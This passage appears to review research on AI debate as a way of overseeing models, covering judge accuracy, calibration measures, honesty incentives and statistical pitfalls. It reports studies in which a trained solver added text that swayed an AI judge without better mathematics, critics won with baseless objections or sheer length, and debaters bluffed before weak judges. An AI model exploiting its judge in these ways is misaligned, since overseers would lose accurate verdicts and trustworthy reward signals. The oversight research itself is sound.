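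Arnesen and colleagues found in 2024 that accuracy rose as debaters grew stronger. During practice debates, they sampled two versions of a speech, estimated how confident the judge would be in the debater's answer after each, and trained the model to favour the version with the higher estimate. They didn't use an answer key. They then tested copies of the model from different stages of training on 433 questions.

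Judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the fully trained debater than with the model before this training. The two are about 262 rating points apart, so accuracy rose by roughly 1.5 percentage points per 100 rating points. Consultants given similar training became more persuasive, with their share of verdicts won rising from 36 to 50 per cent, but the judge became no more accurate.

The flat trend for consultancy helps explain the negative trend in the earlier study. Arnesen and colleagues had first fine-tuned their judge on human verdicts, partly because the original GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72 per cent of the time. With the fine-tuned judge, training the consultants raised their win rate only to about 50 per cent, which places no arithmetic limit on accuracy.

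Training improved the evidence in the debates more clearly than it improved rebuttal. The fully trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before training, while the trained consultant quoted 70 per cent fewer. To test the value of rebuttal, the researchers showed the judge arguments by two consultants who had not seen each other's case. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge's accuracy was 75 per cent with these arguments and 77 per cent with debate. The judge was also as accurate after one-turn debates, which leave no chance to reply, as after two-turn debates. The rise in accuracy may therefore depend on hiding the story from the judge, who would not need the quotes if able to read it.

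### Training that exploits the judge

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the reward. A model that earns reward by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, instead of doing the task better, is reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an opponent prevents this.

They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which wrote a short response to the solution. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest. The critic therefore gained from arguing against every solution, which made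 it the dishonest debater whenever the solver was correct.

"Accuracy" in this experiment means the share of problems the solver gets right, not the share of verdicts the judge gets right. For the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), calculated from the same four counts as balanced accuracy:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts have no relation to the truth. An invented example shows what reward hacking looks like in these measures:

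| Out of 1,000 solutions | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions, accepted by judge | 585 of 650 | 570 of 600 |
| Wrong solutions, accepted by judge | 105 of 350 | 320 of 400 |
| Solver's reward | 69% | 89% |
| Solver's accuracy | 65% | 60% |
| Judge's MCC | 0.62 | 0.23 |

Someone without an answer key would see only the reward, and would think the model was improving.

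In the baseline runs, reward kept rising while the solver's accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. The solver had learned to add text that swayed the judge without improving the mathematics, and one type of addition appeared in about 90 per cent of solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the solver kept its accuracy. The solver's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for the baseline and 77.3 per cent for a model trained with the answer key, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and that model. The researchers consider the lasting accuracy more important than the 2-point gain, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training the baseline.

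A stable MCC corresponds to a flat slope, meaning the judge's reliability did not change as the debaters trained. To check whether the debaters were getting stronger, the researchers matched copies from slightly different stages of training against each other. The solver improved over roughly the first 40 per cent of training and the critic over the first 25 per cent, with no consistent progress after that. The later part of the run therefore shows that the judge stayed reliable under continued training, but not that it would stay reliable against increasingly strong debaters.

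Debate training used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. At any given step, the solver had probably changed less than the baseline solver, so part of the apparent resistance could come from slower training. A baseline run with the same learning rate and number of solver updates as debate training would show whether it does.

Debate also needed restrictions before it worked. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer responses and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. One side had grown stronger than the other. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped responses from growing, but they also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors fully. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that debate training by default leads players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

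Wells, Velja and colleagues reported that outcome in a 2026 research update. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Wells and Velja's team also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with baseless objections. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy, since the model could already solve most of them and Wells and Velja's team had to limit the model's private reasoning to leave room for improvement. Kenton and Janzer's own early runs suggest another possible reason, that the critic had too much freedom. In both experiments the solver improved while the critic misled the judge, so a rise in the solver's accuracy doesn't establish that the judge is reliable.

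How many rounds were useful depended on the judge's strength. When the researchers barred the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, its MCC fell least when the solver could reply to the critic, more with the critic alone, and most in the baseline. With the normal judge, the solver's reply made no difference. Even with the reply, both sides often bluffed and used emphatic language when arguing before the weakened judge.

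A separate test suggests that stronger critics may bring only limited gains because a critic can know which solution is right and still fail to convince the judge. The researchers trained a critic with the answer key while keeping the solver fixed. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on leading the judge to the right verdict.

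### How far the slope supports a forecast

A trend across five debaters is weak evidence, because with five independent points a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. With 20 points, 0.44 is enough, but Khan and colleagues made their 20 debaters from only four models, so the points are not independent. Successive copies from one training run aren't independent either. Several separate training runs give better evidence, and the 2026 study had three for the baseline and four for debate.

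Combining results from different model families can make accuracy appear to rise with persuasiveness even when it falls within each model. In an invented example, a weak model has persuasiveness ratings of 0 and 50 at two levels of best-of-N, and the judge's accuracy is 62 and 61 per cent. A strong model has ratings of 200 and 250, with accuracy of 72 and 71 per cent. A line fitted to all four points rises by 4.6 percentage points per 100 rating points, although accuracy falls as either model becomes more persuasive. Khan and colleagues found that the choice of underlying model was the strongest indicator of persuasiveness, so their data could contain this effect. Varying the persuasiveness of one model at a time avoids it, as Arnesen and colleagues did with stages of training and the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues did with best-of-4.

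In most of these experiments, the same judge's decisions determine both the debaters' ratings and the measured accuracy. Khan and colleagues used separate questions for each, which prevents luck on particular questions from affecting both. But this doesn't show that arguments that persuade one judge would help another find the truth. To test this, researchers can rate debaters with one judge and measure accuracy with another, preferably including human judges. Engels and colleagues avoid relying on one judge for both by taking debater strength from Chatbot Arena, but those ratings measure general ability instead of skill in debate.

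Best-of-N selects only from arguments that a model already produces, while training can teach it new ones, including ways to exploit the judge. Best-of-N may also underestimate the benefits of training. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Gould and colleagues (2026) used best-of-N in place of training and found that adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little. In the 2026 training experiment, critics that did not train alongside the solver did no better than the baseline. Measuring the effects of training requires experiments that train both sides.

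Finally, a linear trend may not continue outside the measured range. At 1.5 percentage points of accuracy per 100 rating points, raising accuracy from 77 to 90 per cent would take about 850 rating points, more than three times the range that Arnesen and colleagues covered. They leave open the possibility that stronger models will find ways to confuse the judge and draw out debates. Researchers can test such a forecast by fitting the line without the strongest debaters and checking whether it predicts the accuracy measured with them. Repeating the check with each new generation of debaters, while keeping the same judge, would show whether the slope holds as the gap between debaters and judge widens.

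## Judge confidence and calibration

Judge accuracy, win rates and Elo ratings usually treat a verdict as a choice between two answers. If a false argument leaves one judge 55 per cent confident in the wrong answer and another 95 per cent confident, each verdict counts as one error. But the judge at 95 per cent is probably less likely to look for more evidence before acting on the answer.

The difference also matters in training, because a debater's reward may depend on the judge's confidence. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters on an estimate of that confidence, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used the share of eight votes. If the reward is the probability the judge gives to the debater's answer, a debater receives 0.95 for a lie the judge believes at 95 per cent and 0.55 for one believed at 55 per cent, barely more than the 0.5 for leaving the judge undecided.

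### Calibration curves and expected calibration error

A judge is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the verdicts they give with 80 per cent confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Researchers draw a calibration curve by grouping verdicts by stated confidence and plotting each group's accuracy against its average confidence. The judge is underconfident at levels where accuracy is higher than confidence, and overconfident where it is lower.

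Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of verdicts in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts at 70 per cent confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 verdicts at 95 per cent confidence, of which 34 are right. Accuracy is 80 per cent in the first group and 85 per cent in the second, so each is 10 points away from the stated confidence and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10. The ECE doesn't show that the judge is underconfident in the first group and overconfident in the second.

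A low ECE doesn't make a judge useful either. If each of the two answers is correct on half the questions, a judge who ignores the debate and always gives each answer a 50 per cent chance of being correct has an ECE of zero.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Two other measures score each verdict by p, the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer:

Brier score = (1 − p)²

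logarithmic score = log₂ p

Researchers average the Brier score or the logarithmic score over all the questions. A perfect Brier score is 0, and lower is better. A perfect logarithmic score is also 0, but all others are negative, so higher is better. Some papers add up the squared errors for both answers, which doubles the Brier score.

With either measure, judges get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. If the judge's answer has a chance q of being right and the judge states a confidence of c, the expected Brier score is

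q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = q(1 − q) + (c − q)²

which is lowest when c = q. The two measures differ in how heavily they penalise confident errors. A judge who gives the correct answer only 5 per cent has a Brier score of 0.90 and a logarithmic score of −4.3, compared with 0.25 and −1 for a judge who says 50 per cent. As the probability approaches zero, the Brier score approaches 1, while the logarithmic score falls without limit.

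### Splitting the Brier score

Suppose a judge is right 88 per cent of the time and always states the same confidence. The formula above gives a Brier score of about 0.123 if that confidence is 75 per cent, 0.106 if it is 88 per cent and 0.111 if it is 95 per cent.

Splitting the score into three parts shows how much of it comes from calibration. Take the probability that the judge gives to whichever answer appears first, and group the verdicts by that probability. Then

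Brier score = calibration part − discrimination part + base-rate part

- **Calibration part:** the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the first answer is correct in that group.
- **Discrimination part:** the average squared gap between how often the first answer is correct in each group and how often it is correct overall. It grows as the judge gets better at telling the two answers apart.
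- **Base-rate part:** f(1 − f), where f is how often the first answer is correct overall. It depends on the questions and not on the judge, and it is 0.25 when the correct answer comes first half the time.

The table assumes such an even split, and judges who are equally accurate whichever answer comes first:

| Judge | Calibration part | Discrimination part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
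| Right 78% of the time, says 78% | 0 | 0.078 | 0.172 |
| Right 88% of the time, says 75% | 0.017 | 0.144 | 0.123 |
| Right 88% of the time, says 88% | 0 | 0.144 | 0.106 |
| Right 88% of the time, says 95% | 0.005 | 0.144 | 0.111 |

The judge who is right 78 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but has a worse Brier score than the overconfident judge in the last row. A lower Brier score therefore doesn't by itself show better calibration.

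Khan and colleagues found lower Brier scores for human judges in debate than in consultancy, and took this to mean better calibration. But those judges were right 88 per cent of the time in debate and 78 per cent in consultancy, so debate could have had the lower Brier score even if both groups were perfectly calibrated. The paper's calibration curves are better evidence for the claim.

### What human judges' confidence was worth

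Michael and colleagues built the logarithmic score into their experiment. Judges entered a probability for each answer at every turn, then either ended the session or paid a small penalty to continue. A chart showed them the score they would get if either answer turned out to be correct. The final score was

log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

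Judges competed on a leaderboard, but their pay didn't depend on their scores. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. Debaters' scores didn't include a length penalty, because a penalty might have led debaters who expected to lose to try to lose quickly.

| Setting | Judge accuracy | Average judge score | ECE of final verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
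| Human debate | 84% | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 74% | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 78% | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 80% | −1.16 | 0.17 |

A judge who said 50 per cent at the start and stopped would have scored −1. In every setting except human debate, the average judge scored lower than that, despite being right at least 74 per cent of the time. The paper attributes this to the length penalty, but human consultancies lasted four rounds on average, so the penalty accounts for only about 0.2 of their average score of −1.24. Confident errors can explain the rest. Without the penalty, a judge who is right 74 per cent of the time scores −0.83 by always stating 74 per cent and −1.18 by always stating 95 per cent. If this judge always states more than about 91 per cent, the score is worse than for always saying 50 per cent.

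Judges were better calibrated in human debates than in human consultancies, with an ECE of 0.11 against 0.17. Even a perfectly calibrated judge would show some error by chance, and more in a smaller sample. With verdicts in five equal groups, such a judge's average ECE would be about 0.07 for the 96 consultancies and 0.06 for the 154 debates, so sample size explains little of the difference.

In all four settings, judges were overconfident when they stated a confidence of 90 per cent or more. In human debates, verdicts with at least 95 per cent confidence were right 88 per cent of the time, only four points above overall accuracy. Below 90 per cent, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies.

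When the researchers included the probabilities from every turn, not just the final ones, debates between copies of GPT-4 had the lowest ECE. The researchers suggest this was because many of those probabilities were between 50 and 60 per cent, where judges were better calibrated. A low ECE in this setting may therefore partly reflect judges who had learned little.

Michael and colleagues wanted judges to give probabilities so that debate could "fail gracefully". Some arguments may be too complex for any judge to settle, and a judge who stays near 50 per cent on those questions avoids being confidently wrong. But failing gracefully depends on good calibration at high confidence, where their judges were weakest.

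### Selective accuracy

If a wrong verdict would be harmful, a developer can discard the verdicts that the judge was unsure about. Selective accuracy is the accuracy of the verdicts that remain, and coverage is the share that remains. In the human test by Khan and colleagues, judges stated confidences between 5 and 95 per cent. In debates where judges asked no questions, dropping verdicts below 75 per cent confidence gave a coverage of 65 per cent and a selective accuracy of 94 per cent.

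At the overall accuracy of 88 per cent, the filter keeps about 61 right and 4 wrong verdicts out of every 100, and discards about 27 right and 8 wrong ones. It removes two thirds of the errors but also more than a quarter of the right verdicts. The discarded verdicts were right about 77 per cent of the time, although the judges' confidence in each was below 75 per cent. This fits the paper's finding that human judges of debates were underconfident.

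Selective accuracy depends only on how verdicts rank by confidence. If every judge lowered every confidence by ten points, the ranking would not change, and neither would accuracy at 65 per cent coverage. A judge can therefore have excellent selective accuracy and poor calibration. A confidence threshold of 75 per cent may keep many more verdicts in one protocol than in another, so protocols are best compared at equal coverage. In the tests with people, debate was more accurate than consultancy at every threshold.

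The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues shows a weaker benefit. Accuracy after debate rose from 61.3 per cent for all verdicts to 74 per cent for those with a confidence of at least 75 on a 100-point scale. Raising the threshold to 85 left only 27.6 per cent of the verdicts, and a quarter of those were still wrong.

Researchers can also weight judgments by confidence when several people judge the same question. Khan and colleagues added up the judges' confidence in each answer and picked the answer with the higher total. With up to six judges per question, this raised accuracy in debate from 88 per cent to between 95 and 98 per cent. Much of this gain may come from having more judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, weighted votes were right in only two more of the 72 three-person groups than simple majority votes were.

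### Overconfident model judges

Khan and colleagues measured a model judge's confidence using the probabilities that GPT-4-Turbo assigned to the letters A and B as its next output. The model read the same transcripts as the human judges and was overconfident in every protocol. It was better calibrated in debates where a person had asked questions, probably because it could read that person's comments. Debate had higher selective accuracy than consultancy at every level of coverage, and even the most confident verdicts in consultancy were not very accurate.

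Swapping the order of the answers showed the problem more directly. The researchers expected GPT-4-Turbo to be close to 50 per cent confident whenever the swap reversed its verdict. Its average confidence was lower in those cases, but in 25 per cent of cases it contradicted itself while staying more than 98 per cent confident. The paper is unclear about whether this is a quarter of all cases or of the reversed ones. One of two opposite verdicts must be wrong, so the judge was right only half the time in these cases. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders would bring its confidence to about 50 per cent.

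The researchers expected GPT-4-Base, the version of GPT-4 without the training that turns a model into an assistant, to give better calibrated probabilities. They couldn't use it as a judge because it always chose answer A.

### Confidence before and after a debate

Carro and colleagues asked for confidence before and after each session, on a scale from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100 ("extremely confident"). These ratings can show whether confidence rose or fell, but they can't be used directly to calculate an ECE or a Brier score because they aren't probabilities. Someone guessing between two answers should state a probability of 50 per cent, but might reasonably choose 0 on this scale.

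Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 without making them more accurate. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68, but also raised accuracy. If experimenters had measured only confidence, consultancy would have looked like the better protocol. Group discussion after a debate also raised confidence, from 66 to 71, while accuracy barely changed.

Debate also made some people more confident in wrong answers. Among participants who began with a false view of the general topic, average confidence rose from 61 to 70, although accuracy improved from 20 per cent to only 44 per cent.

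Among model judges that were not instructed to hold particular beliefs, four of the five commercial models changed their confidence by less than one point after debate. These four included GPT-5.2, even though its accuracy improved. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence fell from 86 to 85, while its accuracy fell by six percentage points.

The copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that were told what to believe suggest more clearly that confidence can be uninformative. After debate, the copies with true beliefs were nearly always right and those with false beliefs were nearly always wrong, but their average confidence was almost the same, at 82 and 80. The confidence of Gemini 2.5 Pro's copies with false beliefs fell from 94 to 88, but they were still usually wrong. These judges were following instructions, so their confidence may be part of the role. Ordinary judges could be better calibrated, and testing that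 requires measuring their accuracy at each level of confidence.

### The reward for telling the truth

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, use the judge's probabilities to measure how much a protocol rewards honesty. Their agent score difference (ASD) compares what an AI earns by arguing for the true answer with what the same AI earns by arguing for the false one:

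ASD = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the AI argues for it, and p_false is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the AI argues for that instead. The logarithms are natural. The two probabilities come from separate sessions, so they need not add up to 1.

In the paper's example, the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. The judge picks the AI's answer both times, so a count of wins shows no advantage for honesty. The ASD is log(0.8) − log(0.6) = 0.29, so an AI rewarded with the logarithm of the judge's probability scores higher by telling the truth. The effect on its behaviour depends on how strongly it responds to reward. In one model of choice from the paper, an AI that responds moderately would tell the truth 57 per cent of the time, and one that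 always picked the higher-scoring option would always tell the truth.

Accuracy can also be high when the reward for honesty is zero. As with open roles, a judge who believes whatever a capable AI chooses to argue will usually be right. But the AI would earn as much by lying as by telling the truth, so the ASD is zero. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues equate this kind of trust with having no oversight.

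When two identical copies of a model debate and write at the same time, the judge reads the same arguments whichever side each copy takes. The two probabilities then add up to 1, and the ASD is the logarithm of the judge's odds on the correct answer. If the judge's confidence in the correct answer rises from 60 to 90 per cent, the ASD rises from 0.41 to 2.20, even though the winner is the same.

The researchers tested the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, as debaters and consultants. To avoid infinite values when a probability is zero, they replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which put the ASD on a scale from −2 to 2. They also scored the judge's probabilities with a negative Brier score summed over both answers, so a perfect judge scores 0 and one that always gives 50 per cent scores −0.5.

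| Protocol | ASD | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | −0.16 to −0.14 |
| Direct answering | 1.24 | −0.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 | −0.34 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | −0.63 to −0.55 |

An ASD of 1.42 means the judge gave the right answer an average probability of 86 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for direct answering. The advantage of debate is modest, and the paper describes the experiment as small and demonstrative.

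Consultancy did far worse than a single argument. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that asking questions makes the judge easier to manipulate. The instructions may also have contributed, because they told consultants, but not the other AIs, that their arguments didn't have to be correct.

An overconfident judge can inflate the ASD. Suppose a judge is right after 76 per cent of self-play debates. With the logarithmic version, the average ASD is 0.60 if the judge always states 76 per cent confidence and 2.39 if it always states 99 per cent. The overconfident judge creates a larger gap between the rewards for truth and falsehood, but is no better at recognising the truth. Researchers should therefore report the judge's own score as well. In this experiment, that score was also better with debate than with direct answering, so greater confidence alone doesn't explain the higher ASD.

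The paper also reports that the ASD in debate rose with the debaters' expected score, a measure of their persuasiveness, and presents this as a replication of the trend found by Khan and colleagues. But when the debaters are identical copies writing at the same time, both quantities come from the same judge probability, so some of the association results from how they are calculated.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work should also look at the lowest ASD a protocol produces, because rare failures could be catastrophic. An average ASD, like an average win rate, can hide questions on which lying is the better strategy.

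## Ceiling effects and small samples

A change in a judge's score can mislead if the score starts so close to its limit that it can move in only one direction, or if there are too few debates to tell a real change from luck. Both problems affect a 2026 experiment on fact-check queries, in which giving judges a way to check claims seemed to make the judges less accurate.

### An experiment with fact-check queries

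A fact-check query lets the judge ask whether the source material supports a debater's claim. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, and prepared 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, read the relevant description and debated each question three times, producing 318 transcripts. The judge couldn't read the description, but it could send a limited number of queries to another copy of the model, which had the description and replied "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

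Two judges, another copy of Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Llama 3 8B, read every transcript. The table shows how many debates the dishonest side won, calculated from the published percentages.

| Queries allowed | Large judge | Small judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 318 (1.9%) | 59 of 318 (18.6%) |
| 1 | 28 of 318 (8.8%) | 68 of 318 (21.4%) |
| 2 | 30 of 318 (9.4%) | 83 of 318 (26.1%) |
| 5 | 17 of 318 (5.3%) | 73 of 318 (23.0%) |
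| 20 | 0 of 39 (0%) | not tested |

To find out why, the experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without queries and wrong with them. In about 60 per cent of the large judge's cases, the judge had queried a true or roughly true claim by the honest debater and received a "no". In one case, the judge asked whether, according to the text, a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron without dispute. The text recorded the payment but didn't mention a dispute, so the reply should have been "not addressed". In about 80 per cent of the small judge's cases, the judge had queried a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, received a "yes", and concluded that this debater had the better case.

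### Little room to help, much room to harm

Without queries, the large judge was wrong in only six debates. Adding queries could therefore have lowered the dishonest win rate by at most 1.9 percentage points, but could have raised it by as much as 98. If queries help in some debates and mislead in others, the results for a judge with so few initial errors will mostly show the harm.

The judge can't have learned the answers in training, because the continents are invented. A more likely explanation is that the dishonest debaters argued badly. The experimenter published part of only one debate, about whether a blockade strengthened or weakened a state's economy relative to its rival's. The right answer cites a 60 per cent fall in the rival's toll revenue, and the wrong answer has no figures. The dishonest debater accepted that the state's iron output had overtaken its earlier bronze output,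 and could only call this misleading. The experimenter suggests that Llama 3.3 70B may be too weak to write convincing arguments that are subtly wrong.

The small judge had 59 errors to correct, so it had more room to improve, but queries didn't help it either. The ceiling effect therefore can't be the only reason queries showed no benefit.

### The choice of scale

Two queries added 24 wrong verdicts for each judge, a rise of 7.5 points in both cases. Whether they harmed the judges equally depends on the scale:

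| Effect of two queries | Large judge | Small judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the dishonest win rate | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Wrong verdicts multiplied by | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Fall in the correct-answer advantage | 293 Elo points | 76 Elo points |
| Right verdicts lost (net) | 7.7% | 9.3% |

The Elo scale stretches differences near 100 per cent accuracy, which makes the large judge look much more affected than the small one. The large judge's advantage fell from 686 to 393 points, while the small judge's fell from 257 to 181. Measured by the share of correct verdicts lost, the small judge looks slightly more affected.

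The best scale depends on how someone will use the verdicts. If each wrong verdict does the same harm, 24 extra errors are equally bad for either judge, and percentage points are the right unit. Someone who needs 20 right verdicts in a row has more reason to care about the ratio. If errors are independent, the large judge's chance of giving 20 right verdicts in a row falls from 68 to 14 per cent.

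The Elo scale also magnifies chance differences near the ceiling. If the large judge had made three errors instead of six, its advantage would have been 122 points higher, while three fewer errors by the small judge would have added only 11 points. With 20 queries and no errors, the formula gives an infinite advantage. A claim such as "queries harm strong judges more than weak ones" needs to come with the raw counts, so that readers can check whether it holds on other scales.

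### What sets the ceiling

The highest attainable score is often below 100 per cent, most obviously when the answer key contains mistakes. If the key marks the wrong one of two answers as correct on 10 per cent of questions, a perfect judge scores 90 per cent. Mistakes in the key also make improvements look smaller. With the same key, a true improvement from 80 to 90 per cent appears as a rise from 74 to 82 per cent, provided the judge's own errors are unrelated to those in the key.

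Elasky and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks they considered for test questions were either too easy or unreliably labelled. They rejected BigCodeBench, APPS and OMNI-Math because of poor labels. They dropped ZebraLogic, Knights and Knaves, HumanEval+ and ARC-AGI because their models already scored about as high as label accuracy allowed.

A mostly automated review of BigCodeBench found 1,231 faults, 927 of them serious enough to affect whether a program passes. One task supplies three files whose names all become "txt" once a program removes the special characters. The test required three files with that same name, which a file system doesn't allow, so correct programs failed because they added something to keep the names distinct. The faults also included 243 tests so weak that a trivial program could pass them.

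The judge's own mistakes may also limit the accuracy a debate can reach. Khan and colleagues' expert judge, a model with access to the full story, was right 92.5 per cent of the time, so a debate that supplied every relevant passage might still leave that judge wrong on seven or eight questions in a hundred. Good arguments could raise its accuracy above that level by helping it interpret the passages.

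When judges already know most of the answers, any protocol has few errors to correct. In the October 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash gave the right answer in 184 of 198 cases before reading a debate. Debate corrected six of the model's 14 errors and overturned none of its right answers, yet accuracy rose by only three points.

A stronger judge can shrink a protocol's measured benefit in the same way. Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen3.5-122B the programming transcripts that Qwen3.5-35B had judged. After consultancy, the larger judge's macro-F1 was 0.805, compared with 0.692 for the smaller one. After debate, the two scored almost the same, at 0.837 and 0.833, so debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14 points with the smaller judge to about 3 with the larger one.

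The critic may be holding the debate score at this level. In the three pairings that benefited from debate, judges who had read the critic's output scored within three points of the critic's own score at classifying solutions. If judges mostly adopt the critic's view, improving the judge won't raise the score much further.

### Judges too weak to use an argument

A feature can also appear useless because the judge can't use any argument. With assigned roles, such a judge is right about half the time whatever the debaters write, which is a floor effect.

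The small open models in the study by Carro and colleagues came close to this. After debate, Gemma 3 4B was right 67.7 per cent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, and 27.3 per cent when it came second. The order of the arguments strongly influenced its verdicts, although its average accuracy of 47.5 per cent looks like guessing. Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.3 and 42.4 per cent in the same two orders.

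Testing only one order of arguments would have led to opposite conclusions about debate, depending on which order was used. Among copies of Gemma instructed to hold the true general view of a topic, accuracy started at 77 per cent. It rose to 95 per cent when the true argument came first and fell to 29 per cent when it came second.

A judge that always picked the first argument would score 100 per cent when the honest side went first and zero when it went second, so its average would stay at 50 per cent however good the arguments were. Experimenters can check for this before testing a feature by giving the judge some easy debates, in which the dishonest side writes nonsense. If the judge still scores about 50 per cent, a null result is not evidence that the feature has no effect.

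The weak judges that Elasky and colleagues tested failed differently. Qwen3-4B scored well above chance, but when it had read a critique, it checked the solution itself in only 25 to 53 per cent of its correct verdicts, compared with 61 to 67 per cent without one. A better critic might not have helped, because the judge was summarising arguments instead of testing them.

### How precise a score is

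If a judge has a true accuracy of p, its score on n independent debates will typically miss p by about one standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

A 95 per cent confidence interval contains the true rates that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score. In the Wilson interval, which suits small samples, each candidate rate has its own standard error. These are the intervals for a judge who is right about 80 per cent of the time, at four sample sizes from debate research:

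| Judgements | Where this number occurs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | test with 20 fact-check queries | 64% to 89% |
| 47 | questions in Khan and colleagues' human debate test | 67% to 90% |
| 128 | questions per task in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues | 72% to 86% |
| 318 | transcripts in the fact-check experiment | 75% to 84% |

Several people judged each of the 47 questions in the human test, so its published averages are more precise than a single set of 47 verdicts. But the interval doesn't shrink in proportion to the extra judgements, because they cover the same 47 questions.

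A simpler method calculates the standard error from the observed score, but for 0 errors in 39 debates it gives a standard error of zero, as if the true error rate were certainly zero. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0 to 9.0 per cent. A judge that is wrong 9 per cent of the time would get 39 debates in a row right about 2.5 per cent of the time, which is just within what a 95 per cent interval allows.

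The experimenter describes the large judge as performing perfectly with 20 queries. But its error rate with five queries was 5.3 per cent, and a judge with that error rate would have about a 12 per cent chance of making no errors in 39 debates. At the 1.9 per cent rate seen without queries, the chance would be 48 per cent. The result doesn't show that 20 queries are better than none, and it is only weak evidence that they are better than five.

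### Three transcripts of one question

These calculations assume that every debate is a separate observation. In the fact-check experiment, three transcripts share each question. If a wrong answer is unusually tempting, it will probably tempt the judge in all three, so 318 transcripts contain less information than 318 debates on different questions. The loss depends on ρ, the correlation between verdicts on transcripts of the same question:

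effective number of debates = 318 ÷ (1 + 2ρ)

The effective sample size would be 318 if the three verdicts on each debate were unrelated (ρ = 0), and 106, the number of debates, if they always agreed (ρ = 1).

The correction changes the conclusion about the small judge. Its dishonest win rate rose from 18.6 per cent with no queries to 26.1 per cent with two. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if queries had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below .05. The table treats the two conditions as if they used separate debates:

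| Correlation between transcripts | Effective debates | p-value, small judge | p-value, large judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 318 | .022 | below .001 |
| 0.5 | 159 | .11 | .004 |
| 1 | 106 | .19 | .02 |

The large judge's extra errors would remain significant even if its three verdicts always agreed, but the small judge's result stops being significant once the correlation between verdicts exceeds about 0.18. Both judges lost the same number of points, but the large judge started with so few errors that 24 more are hard to attribute to chance.

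The 39 transcripts in the 20-query test may come from as few as 13 questions. If so, and if verdicts on the same question always agreed, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 23 per cent instead of 9 per cent.

### Comparing verdicts on the same debates

The fact-check experiment used the same transcripts with and without queries, so a paired test can compare the two conditions using only the verdicts that changed. If queries had no effect, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

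The large judge had only six errors for queries to correct, so the test could have found a significant benefit only if queries corrected all six and caused no new ones. The chance of six changes all going the same way is 2 × (½)⁶ = .031, which is just significant. If queries had corrected five and left one, the p-value would have been .063.

For larger numbers, let b be the verdicts that changed from right to wrong and c those that changed from wrong to right. McNemar's test uses

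z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

and a z beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the .05 level. For the small judge with two queries, b − c is 24, but the published rates don't give b and c separately. If the counts were 36 and 12, z would be 3.5. If they were 60 and 36, it would be 2.4.

Clustering matters here too, because a query may mislead the judge in the same way in all three debates on a question. In the worst case, this divides z by √3. The small judge's z is then 2.0 in the first example and 1.4 in the second, so its result would be significant only in the first. The large judge had only six errors to correct, so its z is at least 4.0 before this adjustment and 2.3 after it.

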